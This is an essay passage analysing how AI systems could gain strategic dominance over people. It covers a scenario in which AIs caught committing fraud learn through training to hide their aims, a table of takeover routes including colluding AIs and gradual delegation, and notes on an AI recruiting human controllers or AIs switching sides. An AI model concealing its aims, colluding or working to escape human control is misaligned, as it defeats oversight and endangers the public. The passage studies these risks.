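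People might also hand over control gradually without any contest. In one commenter's scenario, companies catch AIs committing offenses such as accounting fraud. They apply a standard training method until the fraud seems to stop, and regulators make the method compulsory. The AIs have only learned to hide their aims, but every company sees an improvement and hands over more work. Eventually AI runs enough of the economy to do catastrophic damage. The commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each decision makes sense on its own but the combined effect is dangerous.

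Edelman was more optimistic because companies have a strong motive to avoid AI that works against them. Unlike pollution, which mostly harms other people, a dishonest AI employee harms the company that uses it. This motive should help with fraud a company can detect, but much less with aims that do the company no harm for years.

Organisations can gradually hand most decisions to AI without the change seeming dramatic. If each year they gave AI 10% of the decisions people still made, people would make about half of all decisions after six or seven years and 12% after 20.

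| Route to dominance | What it requires | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Technological lead | Engineering far better than the defenders' AI can do | Defenders with AI of similar quality |
| Numbers | Many AIs with compatible aims | Independently built AIs that check one another |
| Gradual delegation | People who find supervision too slow or costly | Staff who can still do the work and take it back |

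The last route may be the hardest to recognise, because people would choose each step and usually benefit from it. It also makes the date of strategic superiority less important, because a society that has already handed over its decisions could lose control to an AI it would have beaten in a fair contest.

### When a strategic edge decides the outcome

A strategic edge matters most when the two sides have similar resources, the advantage accumulates, and the weaker side can't copy the stronger side. If two investment firms have $10 billion each and one has a private AI that makes slightly better decisions, that firm will probably be ahead after thousands of trades. Its rival may not find out how in time to catch up.

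The edge could disappear if both firms used the same AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, examines what would happen if companies could leave strategy entirely to AI. According to the paper, people would have little to contribute if AI kept finding new and highly profitable "blue ocean" strategies, which open up markets that have no competitors yet. If AI instead led companies into vicious competition, or eventually stopped inventing strategies, people might be able to contribute a lot, but they might still lack the incentive to do so.

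The outcome also depends on who can change the rules. A company can beat its rivals at making deals and still lose to a government that changes the law. An AI agent might have the same problem, since people control courts, banks and power supplies. A strategic advantage would help it most if it could win over some of those people before the rest united against it.

Who controls the AI on the human side could matter more than a moderate edge in strategy. In the contest formula, an agent with the same resources as its opponents and 20% more skill wins 55% of the time. With equal skill, it wins 60% of the time if AIs controlling a fifth of its opponents' resources switch to its side.
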